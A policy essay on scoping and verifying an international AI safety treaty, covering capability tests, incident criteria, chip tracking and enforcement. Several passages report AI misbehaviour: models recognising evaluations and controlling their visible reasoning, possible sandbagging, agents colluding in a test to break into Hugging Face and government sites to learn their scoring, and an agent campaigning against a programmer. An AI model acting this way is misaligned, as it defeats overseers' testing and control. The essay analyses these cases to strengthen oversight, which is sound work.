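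Tests with people are slower. If 5 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task alone and 10 per cent can with a model's help, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The randomised trial of novices from early 2026 had 153 people in total. A government with 30 days of access to a new model could not run a trial nearly six times as large, so it would have to rely on written questions, automated tasks and expert judgement.

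Test results are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result. But if a model obeys a shutdown order while it suspects a test, testers learn little about whether it would obey otherwise. The institute also found that recent models can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to, so reading that reasoning is a weaker check than it used to be.

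A related problem is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of ability. To allow for this, a treaty could cover any model that carries out a successful attack in a test, however small the model is. A failed attack should not be enough to exempt a model above the compute threshold from all the rules. The company would still have to protect the weights and report incidents, for example.

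This approach works best for hacking, where testers can build a realistic target and see whether the attack succeeds. It works less well for biological weapons, because the most informative experiments are slow or too dangerous to run. For irreversible loss of control, testers can look only for component abilities, such as self-copying, and governments would have to agree on how many of those abilities would make a system prohibited.

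### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Governments could also define the treaty's scope by what goes wrong. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to write criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They collected 27 possible factors from AI laws and from rules in other fields, including public health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight questions:

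1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Is it a type that always needs escalation, namely help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was the harm?
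6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

They then applied the questions to ten documented incidents, asking whether the framework would have escalated each one, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. The possible outcomes were to escalate the incident, alert other countries, or discard it. For each incident, the table adds the closest danger on the Compact's list.

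| Incident | Outcome | Closest danger in the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed cyber-espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Cyber attack |
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | None |
| Exposed database of an AI agent platform | Alert | None |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | None |
| AI agent's public campaign against a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Loss of control, in a very mild form |
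| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Military AI that selects targets | Discard | None, unless it involves nuclear command |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | None |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Manipulation |
| Propaganda websites planted in AI training data | Escalate | Manipulation |

The framework escalated five incidents, and two of those have no clear place on the Compact's list. It discarded the only case about a chemical or biological weapon, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. That decision is defensible, but a treaty that required confirmation could delay the response to a real emergency by weeks. The Compact could let governments send a provisional alert while they find out whether a model helped.

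The study shows how such criteria work but does not establish how often they fail. It covers only ten incidents, and the researchers who wrote the criteria also judged the cases. Some judgements were difficult. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any single category on the framework's numerical scale, so escalating them depended on a judgement about the combined harm.

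Gomez and colleagues also found design faults in existing laws, one of which is that some incidents count only once they cause harm. GCSP's article cites California's law as requiring companies to report stolen weights, but Gomez and colleagues point out that companies must report a theft only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A company can see that someone has copied its weights but can't see what the thief does with them. GCSP's own list of critical incidents avoids this problem for stolen weights but not for autonomous cyber attacks, which must "cause harm" to count.

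Neither California nor the EU adds up related AI incidents, which matters in cases like the Grok deepfakes. At the peak, Grok users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Any one image might seem too minor for an international response, even though the total does not. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance deal with this by requiring firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

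The World Health Organization's rules offer a simpler model for the Compact. They require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, before anyone knows how many people will fall ill. The Compact could likewise require reports of a few kinds of AI event, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. This is the clearest boundary available for incidents, because officials would only have to establish what happened, not how bad it might become.

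It would also be a poor way to learn about everything else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, finds that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching people about accidents and punishing those responsible, because fear of a fine discourages honest reports. NASA's aviation database avoids this conflict because NASA does not regulate airlines. Pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and many others, because no single group sees all the harm. AI companies also see only part of the harm, so an exchange that collected reports only from them would miss many of the worst effects of their models.

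### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills, is a good check on the Compact's wording. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had communicated and taken part in the break-in. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

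The incident clearly falls within the Compact's list of dangers, since AI agents carried out a cyber attack without authorisation. It would also be reportable under GCSP's definition, which includes behaviour outside intended limits. Governments could argue about whether the attack caused enough harm to count as an autonomous cyber attack, but OpenAI would have to report it even if they hadn't agreed.

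The prohibitions are much less clear. Founding Fuel quotes the Compact as ruling out "AI systems capable of irreversible loss of human control". OpenAI could say that it regained control, so the loss was reversible. A critic could reply that the ban covers what a system is capable of, and that the next group of agents might copy themselves elsewhere before anybody noticed. The same event could therefore be evidence of a banned system or of a containment failure that OpenAI could fix.

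The agents also did their damage during a test, before any release. A rule that took effect only at release would not have required OpenAI to isolate them properly, but one based on training compute could have applied from the start.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Under the Compact's exchange, the EU should have received a report directly, without anyone having to agree on whether the agents were a prohibited system.

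### Whether manipulation belongs on the list

Mass influence campaigns are harder to classify. The Compact lists them among its extreme risks but does not prohibit them, and none of the incidents on GCSP's list clearly covers them. "Behaviour outside intended limits" doesn't fit, because a model that writes propaganda for a government is doing what its operator intended.

In the campaigns in the escalation study, Russia's military intelligence agency funded operations that used AI to mass-produce fake news articles. A network of websites imitating real news outlets then spread them. A related network of more than 280 sites planted propaganda where AI developers were likely to collect training data. When the media-rating company NewsGuard tested ten major chatbots, they repeated that network's claims 33 per cent of the time.

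Supporters of including manipulation can point to the EU's code for general-purpose models, which names four areas of high risk that are nearly the same as the Compact's: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Companies that have signed the code already have to assess manipulation. The specialists in the survey also placed false information among the five most likely sources of the most severe harm. Some of the damage may be permanent, since a country can't easily rerun an election or restore trust in its newspapers.

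The survey's top five also included competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power, which the Compact leaves out, and this weakens the survey's support. NewsGuard's figure shows that propaganda had reached the chatbots, but not that it changed anyone's vote. Companies also often could not report a campaign. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operations, and that even perfect data-sharing between AI developers would not have revealed them.

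A commitment to prevent manipulation also makes it easier for governments to add other subjects. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists large-scale manipulation in the same sentence as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. All of these are serious, and a government that accepts damage to social trust as an extreme risk will find it harder to explain why damage to employment isn't one. The Compact would lose little by dropping manipulation, and states that wanted to act on it could write a separate protocol, using evidence from journalists and election observers as well as companies.

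Harm from companion chatbots shows how this kind of expansion can happen without anybody proposing it. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI figures in which about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of them would have had these problems without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. But there have been reports of hospitalisations and deaths, and the case was escalated under the framework once the separate conversations were treated as a group.

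The Compact's sponsors clearly did not have in mind a chatbot that encourages one lonely user's delusions. ICT4Peace's summary describes manipulation as "coordinated influence campaigns". But when Gomez and colleagues chose their ten incidents, they widened the EU code's category of large-scale manipulation to include psychological harm, and they also classified the Grok deepfakes as manipulation. Officials looking for a legal basis to act on chatbots might widen the category in the same way.

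GCSP's incident list could cover a wider range of ordinary AI failures. A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm despite its developer's instructions is behaving outside its intended limits, so the company might have to report it within 72 hours to a body meant for escaped models and stolen weights. A company whose customer service model promised an unauthorised refund might have to do the same. The drafters could prevent this by counting unintended behaviour only if it involved one of the listed dangers: a weapon, an attack on a computer system, or a model evading its operator's control.

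## Whether compliance could be checked and enforced

A company can report an incident only if it knows about it. Around the middle of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI confirmed this in September but had not noticed the intrusion when it happened, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. If the Compact's 72-hour reporting deadline ran from discovery, OpenAI could have met it while other governments learned nothing for months.

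To enforce any duty in the Compact, other governments would need to detect a breach, prove it to one another without exposing secrets, and then respond. A satellite might show a new data centre but not what its chips are being used for. A government that knows how they are being used may have learned it from a spy it can't name. Even governments that have seen proof may decide that a dispute with the offender would be too damaging.

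### What inspectors would have to see

| Duty | What others would have to observe | Main methods | Breach that is hardest to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most dangerous systems | Large training runs, and what the resulting models can do | Chip records, data-centre inspections, tests | A banned ability in a small or copied model |
| Testing before release | That the released model is the one tested, and that no model skipped the tests | Matching the model's weights, shared evaluations | A model used only inside the company |
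| Incident reporting | Events inside a company | Logs, whistleblowers, reports from victims | An incident the company hides or never notices |
| Release approval | Which models are in use, and who approved them | Checks on products, customers and cloud providers | Secret use by a company or an army |

A company can prove that it tested a particular model by providing evidence about one computing job. To prove that it has no untested models, it has to account for nearly everything its chips have done. Release approval is also hard to check fully. Anyone can see a public release, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks on public products would miss a private disinformation operation. A dishonest company might also recognise the inspectors' questions and fake its answers.

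Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a company's declared computing jobs took place as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. For example, it will build a hidden data centre if inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but find only 30 per cent of hidden data centres.

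All of this applies to large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Limiting a treaty to a few dangers does not make it easy to check if some of them can arise with far less equipment.

### Finding the chips

Large training runs are the easiest activity to find, because they need expensive chips from very few suppliers. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, according to figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

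A data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

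The Compact's high compute threshold makes compliance easier to check. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Ten thousand H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a thousand would take about eight years. A secret run above the Compact's threshold would therefore normally need a site large enough for satellites to see, whereas a much smaller site could quickly pass the lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

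The exception is a large training run spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out such a run together. Twenty groups could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month if the links between them did not slow them down, and they would use only a tenth of the million missing chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

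The simplest way to track chips is to inspect them in person. Inspectors compare serial numbers in the data centre with export records, but the labels carrying them are easy to move. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of setting out non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check people's credentials and make sure that the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper, but an AI-generated feed could show chips that aren't there.

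Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has secretly sold 5 per cent of its chips, a request for 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that it can't produce. This would not be much of a burden, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study, 1,056 Nvidia chips were replaced at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year.

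A third method estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because somebody may have sent the message by a longer route. Smugglers could also use an unusually direct private line to make a chip seem closer than it is, take over the server, or extract the chip's secret key and let another machine answer for it. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply.

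Location checks are probably the new technical method closest to wide use. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported advanced chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

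These tools are meant to help the United States track chips it sells abroad. China would be unlikely to accept them in a treaty unless its own inspectors could check chips in the United States. China also makes its own AI chips, and its factories would have to submit to the same tracking.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the chip-hours available with those the company can account for. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. If the company can prove how it used 200 million, the remaining 16 million are too few for a secret run of that size, unless it adds unexplained hours from other sites or later months.

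The 200 million would be hard to prove. The company could say its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a model. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the declared jobs and check whether the results match, but the samples would contain trade secrets, so the inspectors would need a computing cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power meters are less intrusive, but a company could disguise one kind of work as another.

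Another method is to limit how much data can leave a small group of chips. Inspectors could connect 128 chips to one another with fast cables but leave them only a slow link to the outside. An answer to a customer, at a few thousand bytes, would pass through easily. Ordinary distributed training of a trillion-parameter model may require exchanging about two trillion bytes for each uncompressed update, so the slow link would make it impractical. Better compression could weaken the method, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart see progress in distributed training as a central difficulty.

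Inspectors could also record the data that chips send and receive. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept data moving between chips and check it against the company's declarations. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. The record would be raw evidence of how the company used its chips, so inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

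The chips could do some of the checking. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. This method might eventually have the smallest margin of error, but a government that owns the building where the chips are kept has unlimited time to attack them. It may also suspect that a foreign manufacturer has put a back door in the chips. If the same feature let outsiders switch the chips off, few governments would want to depend on it, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

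Most of these methods are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority needed years of research, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues thought governments could probably evade the technical ones until researchers made substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions as unfinished in July 2026. More encouragingly, Scher and Thiergart note that governments can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. An inspector who can visit at any time, install cameras and count cables doesn't need a perfect chip, but governments like this kind of access least.

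### Proving what happened without giving away secrets

When inspectors test a foreign model, both sides have secrets to protect. The developer doesn't want the inspectors to copy the model's weights, and the inspectors don't want the developer to see their test questions, which might describe how to make a weapon or help the developer train the model to pass.

*Confidential computing* is a hardware feature that could protect both. The two sides approve a program in advance, put their encrypted data into it and receive only the result. The chip can also compute a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters a single weight. If the tested model and the released model have the same hash, they are the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

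In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a practical way to prove two models are the same was one to four years away. At the time, confidential computing on the H100 worked only with a single chip, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Companies also often change a model between testing and release, and even a trivial change produces a new hash, so they would have to repeat the tests or keep a secure record showing how little the model had changed. These checks would not make the tests better at finding dangerous abilities.

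The program might reveal only whether the model passed, which exposes almost nothing. But if the model failed, the accused government would ask to see the evidence, and other governments would want to know whether the failure showed a real danger or came from a bad question. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then demand more intrusive checks, and in an emergency ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips. Demanding more information would also increase the risk of a leak.

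Current American practice would be a poor basis for this kind of proof. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute noted in August 2026 that neither the Trump administration's framework for reviewing models nor the government's evaluations are public. Secrecy may keep dangerous details from criminals, but China or Brazil could not rely on a model's passing the American evaluations if they didn't know what the government had tested.

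### Incidents and copied weights

A company can hide an incident without a data centre, and may only need a dozen employees to keep quiet. Other governments would depend on victims, leaks and people inside the company to find out.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think states could set one up in less than a year. They suggest guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. How well this works depends on how many people know about a breach. If each of them has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 87 per cent with 200 people and about 10 per cent with ten. A large training run involves many engineers, builders and suppliers, but only a small security team may know about an escaped agent. In a country that jails informers, each person's chance of reporting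 a breach could be much lower.

Logs would help investigators examine incidents that the company hasn't noticed. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a model's inputs and outputs adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running it. The Compact could require companies to keep these records in a form they can't secretly alter, and investigators could search them after a suspicious event. Customers would have good reason to object to a permanent record of everything they asked, so the logs would need strict access rules and a date for deletion.

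Copied model weights are even harder to detect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which is too small for satellites to find. A thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it, so inspectors who account for clusters of thousands of chips would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when few people are running it.

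The Compact would have to prevent theft, since it could not count on detecting a stolen copy later. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a few closely monitored data centres with strong protection against insiders. This can't work once a developer has published the weights. To guard against copying, the Compact's most useful requirements may be routine security measures such as locks, access records and background checks, which inspectors can verify before a theft happens.

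### What happens after a breach

Research on verification usually doesn't cover what happens after inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten say they don't cover the response to a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Baker and colleagues say the other parties could respond to a violation by no longer complying themselves, imposing sanctions, restricting exports, withdrawing security guarantees or shared benefits, or attacking the offender's computers or buildings. Nearly all of these responses hurt the country that uses them. If China hid a training run and the United States responded by abandoning its own tests, both countries would have dangerous programmes.

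Even perfect detection won't deter cheating if other countries are too unlikely to punish it. Suppose a government would gain $10 billion by cheating, inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching it, and other countries would then have a 25 per cent chance of agreeing on a $30 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $6 billion, which is less than the gain. Perfect detection would raise it only to $7.5 billion. Keeping detection at 80 per cent but doubling the chance of agreement to 50 per cent would raise it to $12 billion, which is more than the government would gain.

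Governments would also have to decide whom to punish. A Chinese company might break the rules without Beijing's knowledge, or a customer might misuse a cloud provider's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest asking who reported the violation. A government that reports one of its own companies is probably not an accomplice, and one that could easily have found out but kept silent deserves more suspicion.

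American companies currently face little of this pressure from Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the industry's largest companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. According to Görgen, the companies' own boards are in charge of audits, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

### Using the market as a penalty

The Strategic Foresight Group suggests that importing countries could partly make up for weak enforcement by the countries that build AI if they imposed their own conditions on the AI they buy, an approach called demand-side governance. In the group's view, rules for developers are structurally weak because they depend on the cooperation of a few states and because models reach markets far beyond the country whose rules applied. Importing countries could set their conditions even if Washington and Beijing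 did nothing.

Procurement is the easiest tool to use. A health ministry can write into a contract that the supplier must provide test results, report incidents, allow audits and accept cancellation if it breaks the terms. The ministry may not even need a new law to do this. A certification rule goes further because it can cover private buyers. For example, a financial regulator could let banks use only certified models. The broadest measure is to deny market access by banning the sale of uncertified models to anyone in the country. According to Founding Fuel, demand-side rules also cover how organisations use a model, so a hospital might need staff who can overrule the model and a plan for switching it off.

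Some countries also have leverage because they supply what developers need. The Strategic Foresight Group points to the United Arab Emirates, which plays a large part in AI infrastructure investment. The country could make inspections a condition of investing in a data centre or connecting one to the electricity grid. This would combine demand-side governance with verification, because inspectors could install meters and cameras during construction.

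Few countries have that option. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* notes that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and that most of South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America depends on infrastructure elsewhere.

ICT4Peace reported that a panel at the Compact's launch also discussed using minerals to bargain for fair deals and keep dangerous models out. Africa holds about 30 per cent of the world's reserves of minerals for low-carbon technology and digital infrastructure, according to B20 South Africa's *Africa at the Core of Critical Minerals* (2025). But the ore usually needs processing before use. Experts consulted for Eco-Business' *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean* doubted that a recent American minerals initiative would help producer countries move into processing, and one described China's position as entrenched.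 An African government that withheld its ore to punish an American AI company would hurt its own miners and foreign refiners long before it affected the company. Minerals are more useful when a government is negotiating a supply contract, because it can ask for computing time or safety data as part of the deal.

### One buyer, then four

Suppose Brazil requires an outside safety audit that costs a developer $200 million a year, and the developer's annual profit there before the audit is $150 million. If Brazil keeps the requirement, the developer leaves and Brazil loses access to the model.

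Suppose the same rule is also adopted by South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, where the developer makes annual profits of $250 million, $120 million and $50 million. This brings the total for the four markets to $570 million. If all four countries accept one audit, the developer pays $200 million, stays, and keeps $370 million. If each requires its own audit at the same price, only South Korea is worth the expense. The coalition's strength therefore depends on its members recognising the same certificate as well as being strict.

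The developer will try to break up the group. If it persuades South Korea to drop the rule, the other three are still worth $320 million and it has to comply there. If Brazil leaves too, the remaining $170 million doesn't cover the audit. The developer might offer Brazil a discount or a new research centre, and a Brazilian minister facing an election could find that hard to refuse. Requiring a fixed notice period before a member can drop the rule would make this harder.

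A buyer could also accept tests done for another regulator. Developers that sell their most capable models in Europe already have to evaluate them under the AI Act. If Brazil accepted those results, its extra requirements might cost a developer only a few million dollars, and the developer would probably stay in the Brazilian market even if Brazil acted alone. But Europeans would have chosen which dangers to test for and what counts as a pass. South Africa, for example, might care more about how a model behaves in Zulu, and would need its own laboratory or a shared one to test that.

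A more basic limit of market exclusion is that it can't stop extreme harm from models used elsewhere. Brazil can keep a dangerous medical chatbot out of its hospitals, but that doesn't protect Brazilians from an epidemic that someone starts in another country with a model never sold in Brazil. Market exclusion reduces that risk only if the threat of losing customers changes how developers build and guard their models everywhere. The threat doesn't work on military laboratories because they have no customers.

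### Open weights, foreign clouds and retaliation

No certificate can stop people from downloading a model that its developer has published. Brazil could forbid banks, ministries and local cloud companies to use it, and most of them would obey, but a terrorist would not. The coalition might still deter publication by excluding the developer's other products, but only if the developer sells something in those countries.

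Cloud access is easier to control, but the control would be far from complete. A Brazilian company that pays for a foreign model leaves a contract and a bank record, while a student who uses a foreign account and software that hides her location leaves much less evidence. The rule would therefore work best on large institutions, where a failure of the model could affect the most people, and least well on criminals.

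A developer's home government could retaliate. Washington might call the rule a trade barrier and threaten tariffs, or make it harder for Brazil to buy AI chips. A threatened loss of $1 billion in exports would outweigh most of what a buyer could gain from a safer chatbot. Brazil could defend its rule more easily if it applied the same tests to Brazilian, Chinese and American models, and a coalition would be harder to single out. But the seller's side can usually make the stronger threat, because a country can't easily replace the chips that export controls restrict, while many developers could do without any one customer in the Global South.

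Being cut off would also do more harm as countries came to depend on AI. A hospital that had replaced its night-time radiologists with a model couldn't bring them back in a week. Brazil could reduce the danger by applying the rule only to new models, with plenty of notice, and by ensuring that essential services had a second supplier. It could also keep a tested open-weight model on its own computers, since no foreign company could withdraw it. That would be its best protection against retaliation, although open-weight models are also the kind that most weaken demand-side governance.

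Demand-side governance is therefore most promising for the duties to test models and report incidents, where a company has something to sell and can produce the evidence. A contract could require the supplier to report incidents in other countries, and a company caught hiding an incident would lose the contract. Demand-side governance would do much less to enforce the Compact's bans against a government that wanted a banned system for itself.

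### Who would do the checking

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out four institutions that could work together to govern frontier AI. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to take part in each. Belfield expects that building them could take years or decades.

| Institution | What it would do | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
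| Linked national regulators | Check companies at home, with common tests | Governments keep control | Each has to trust the others' reports |
| International AI agency | Monitor the national regulators and share the benefits of AI | Outside assurance, research and access | Governments may refuse inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Limit advanced chips to countries with approved regulation | Chips | Weak hold on countries that make their own |
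| Allied partnership | Train frontier models in a joint, closely guarded project | A share in the project | China is outside it, at least at first |

National regulators are the natural place to start, because they can demand documents, enter buildings and fine companies, and because the Compact's sponsors want national systems to stay in place. Under Belfield's plan, regulators would first require companies to notify them of frontier training runs. Later they would also assess the risks in advance, audit data centres and decide whether models can be released. But a regulator may be lenient with a company that its government wants to win, a weakness shared by the Compact's second key. It would help if regulators exchanged staff and let their foreign counterparts repeat a few tests on secure hardware.

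The international agency would follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Belfield's version would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes and check whether each country's regulator was doing its job. It would not have to inspect every company, but it would need the right to visit data centres. It would presumably hand serious cases to governments, because inspectors can't impose sanctions.

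The Secure Chips Agreement would enforce compliance by barring countries whose regulation the agency had not approved from importing the most advanced chips. This is more practical than it sounds because many stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers. The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for the plan.

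The allied partnership has the fewest sites to watch and may have the best security. But it would concentrate frontier AI in a group led by the United States, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. China could easily see the earlier phases as preparation for a race. The partnership would therefore be an odd starting point for the Compact, which needs both the United States and China.

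Linked regulators could handle most of the Compact's testing and reporting, with buyers adding pressure through their contracts. The Compact's bans need stronger checks, because a government is unlikely to take its rival's word that it has no forbidden project. Baker and colleagues suggest that if outsiders could verify how a country used its chips, the United States might be able to replace sweeping export bans with narrower limits on dangerous uses. Easier access to American chips might persuade China to let inspectors in, but this incentive would weaken each year as China's own chips improved.

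## What past treaties show about starting narrow

Offering China chips in return for inspections would bring trade into a safety agreement. Political scientists call this *issue linkage*, and it can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Supporters of the Compact would mostly leave such additions for later. At the launch, Martin Müller of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a foundation, suggested finding a common denominator and then building on it, according to ICT4Peace. GCSP's article argues that international regimes normally develop this way, citing civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance.

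### When adding a subject helps

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), assume that governments design agreements to serve their own interests. They expect agreements to cover more subjects when many countries with different interests take part, because each can concede on the subjects it cares about least. They expect the same when a rule benefits some countries at the expense of others, because a concession on another subject can compensate the losers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

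Linkage can also discourage cheating. The United States might tax European wine if it did not expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. But each new subject makes bargaining harder, so governments should add one only if its benefits outweigh the added difficulty.

Koremenos and colleagues call these ideas conjectures and leave testing them to case studies in the same journal issue. The conjectures also concern what governments will choose, not whether the resulting treaty will work. Still, all the conditions in the conjectures apply to AI. Governments want very different things from it, American and Chinese companies would bear most of the cost of testing AI systems, and cheating could bring large gains. This is a reason to doubt that the narrowest agreement is always the easiest to reach.

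Koremenos and colleagues also give a reason a narrow agreement may fail. If governments fix air fares, airlines can compete by offering better meals and wider seats, so an agreement on fares has to restrict those too to be effective. Similarly, a treaty that limited only the compute used to train models would encourage companies to use more compute to run them, so even a narrow AI treaty has to cover the obvious substitutes for whatever it restricts.

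### Why a good record can mislead

In the 1980s and 1990s, some scholars found that governments mostly keep their treaties without the threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and events outside a government's control. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that governments may keep these treaties because the treaties require so little.

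They compare this to a school board member who goes to fifteen concerts in each of two districts and counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make few, although one district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, learning anything from a treaty's record requires knowing how difficult the treaty was to keep.

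Suppose a government gains *g* once by cheating, and then loses *b* in each of the *n* periods during which other countries suspend the treaty. If it values each period's benefits at 95 per cent of the previous period's, the threat of suspension works only if

*g* ≤ *b* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

A two-period suspension can deter a government from cheating if it would gain up to about 1.85*b*, and a permanent suspension can deter one that would gain up to 19*b*. No suspension can deter a government that would gain more than 19*b*.

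In the model used by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A two-period punishment is enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

The Compact's incident register might need only mild penalties, because a government would gain little by withholding most reports. A ban on a system that could give one country a lasting military advantage is much harder to enforce, because a country that cheated might no longer care whether its rivals kept the treaty. Ten years of punctual incident reports would therefore be weak evidence that governments would obey the ban.

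### Many members or demanding duties

A treaty can also start narrow by including few countries rather than covering few subjects. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would attract either many countries that promised little or a few that promised a lot. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds that climate negotiations have confirmed this "with depressing regularity".

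A simple example shows why. Suppose each of 100 identical countries can pay 10 to cut its pollution, and each cut is worth 3 to every country. If three countries acted together, each would receive 9, less than the 10 it paid, but if four did, each would receive 12. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then have no reason to continue. A fifth country would pay 10 to gain 3, so it doesn't join. The treaty stops at four members, although every country would gain 290 if all 100 took part.

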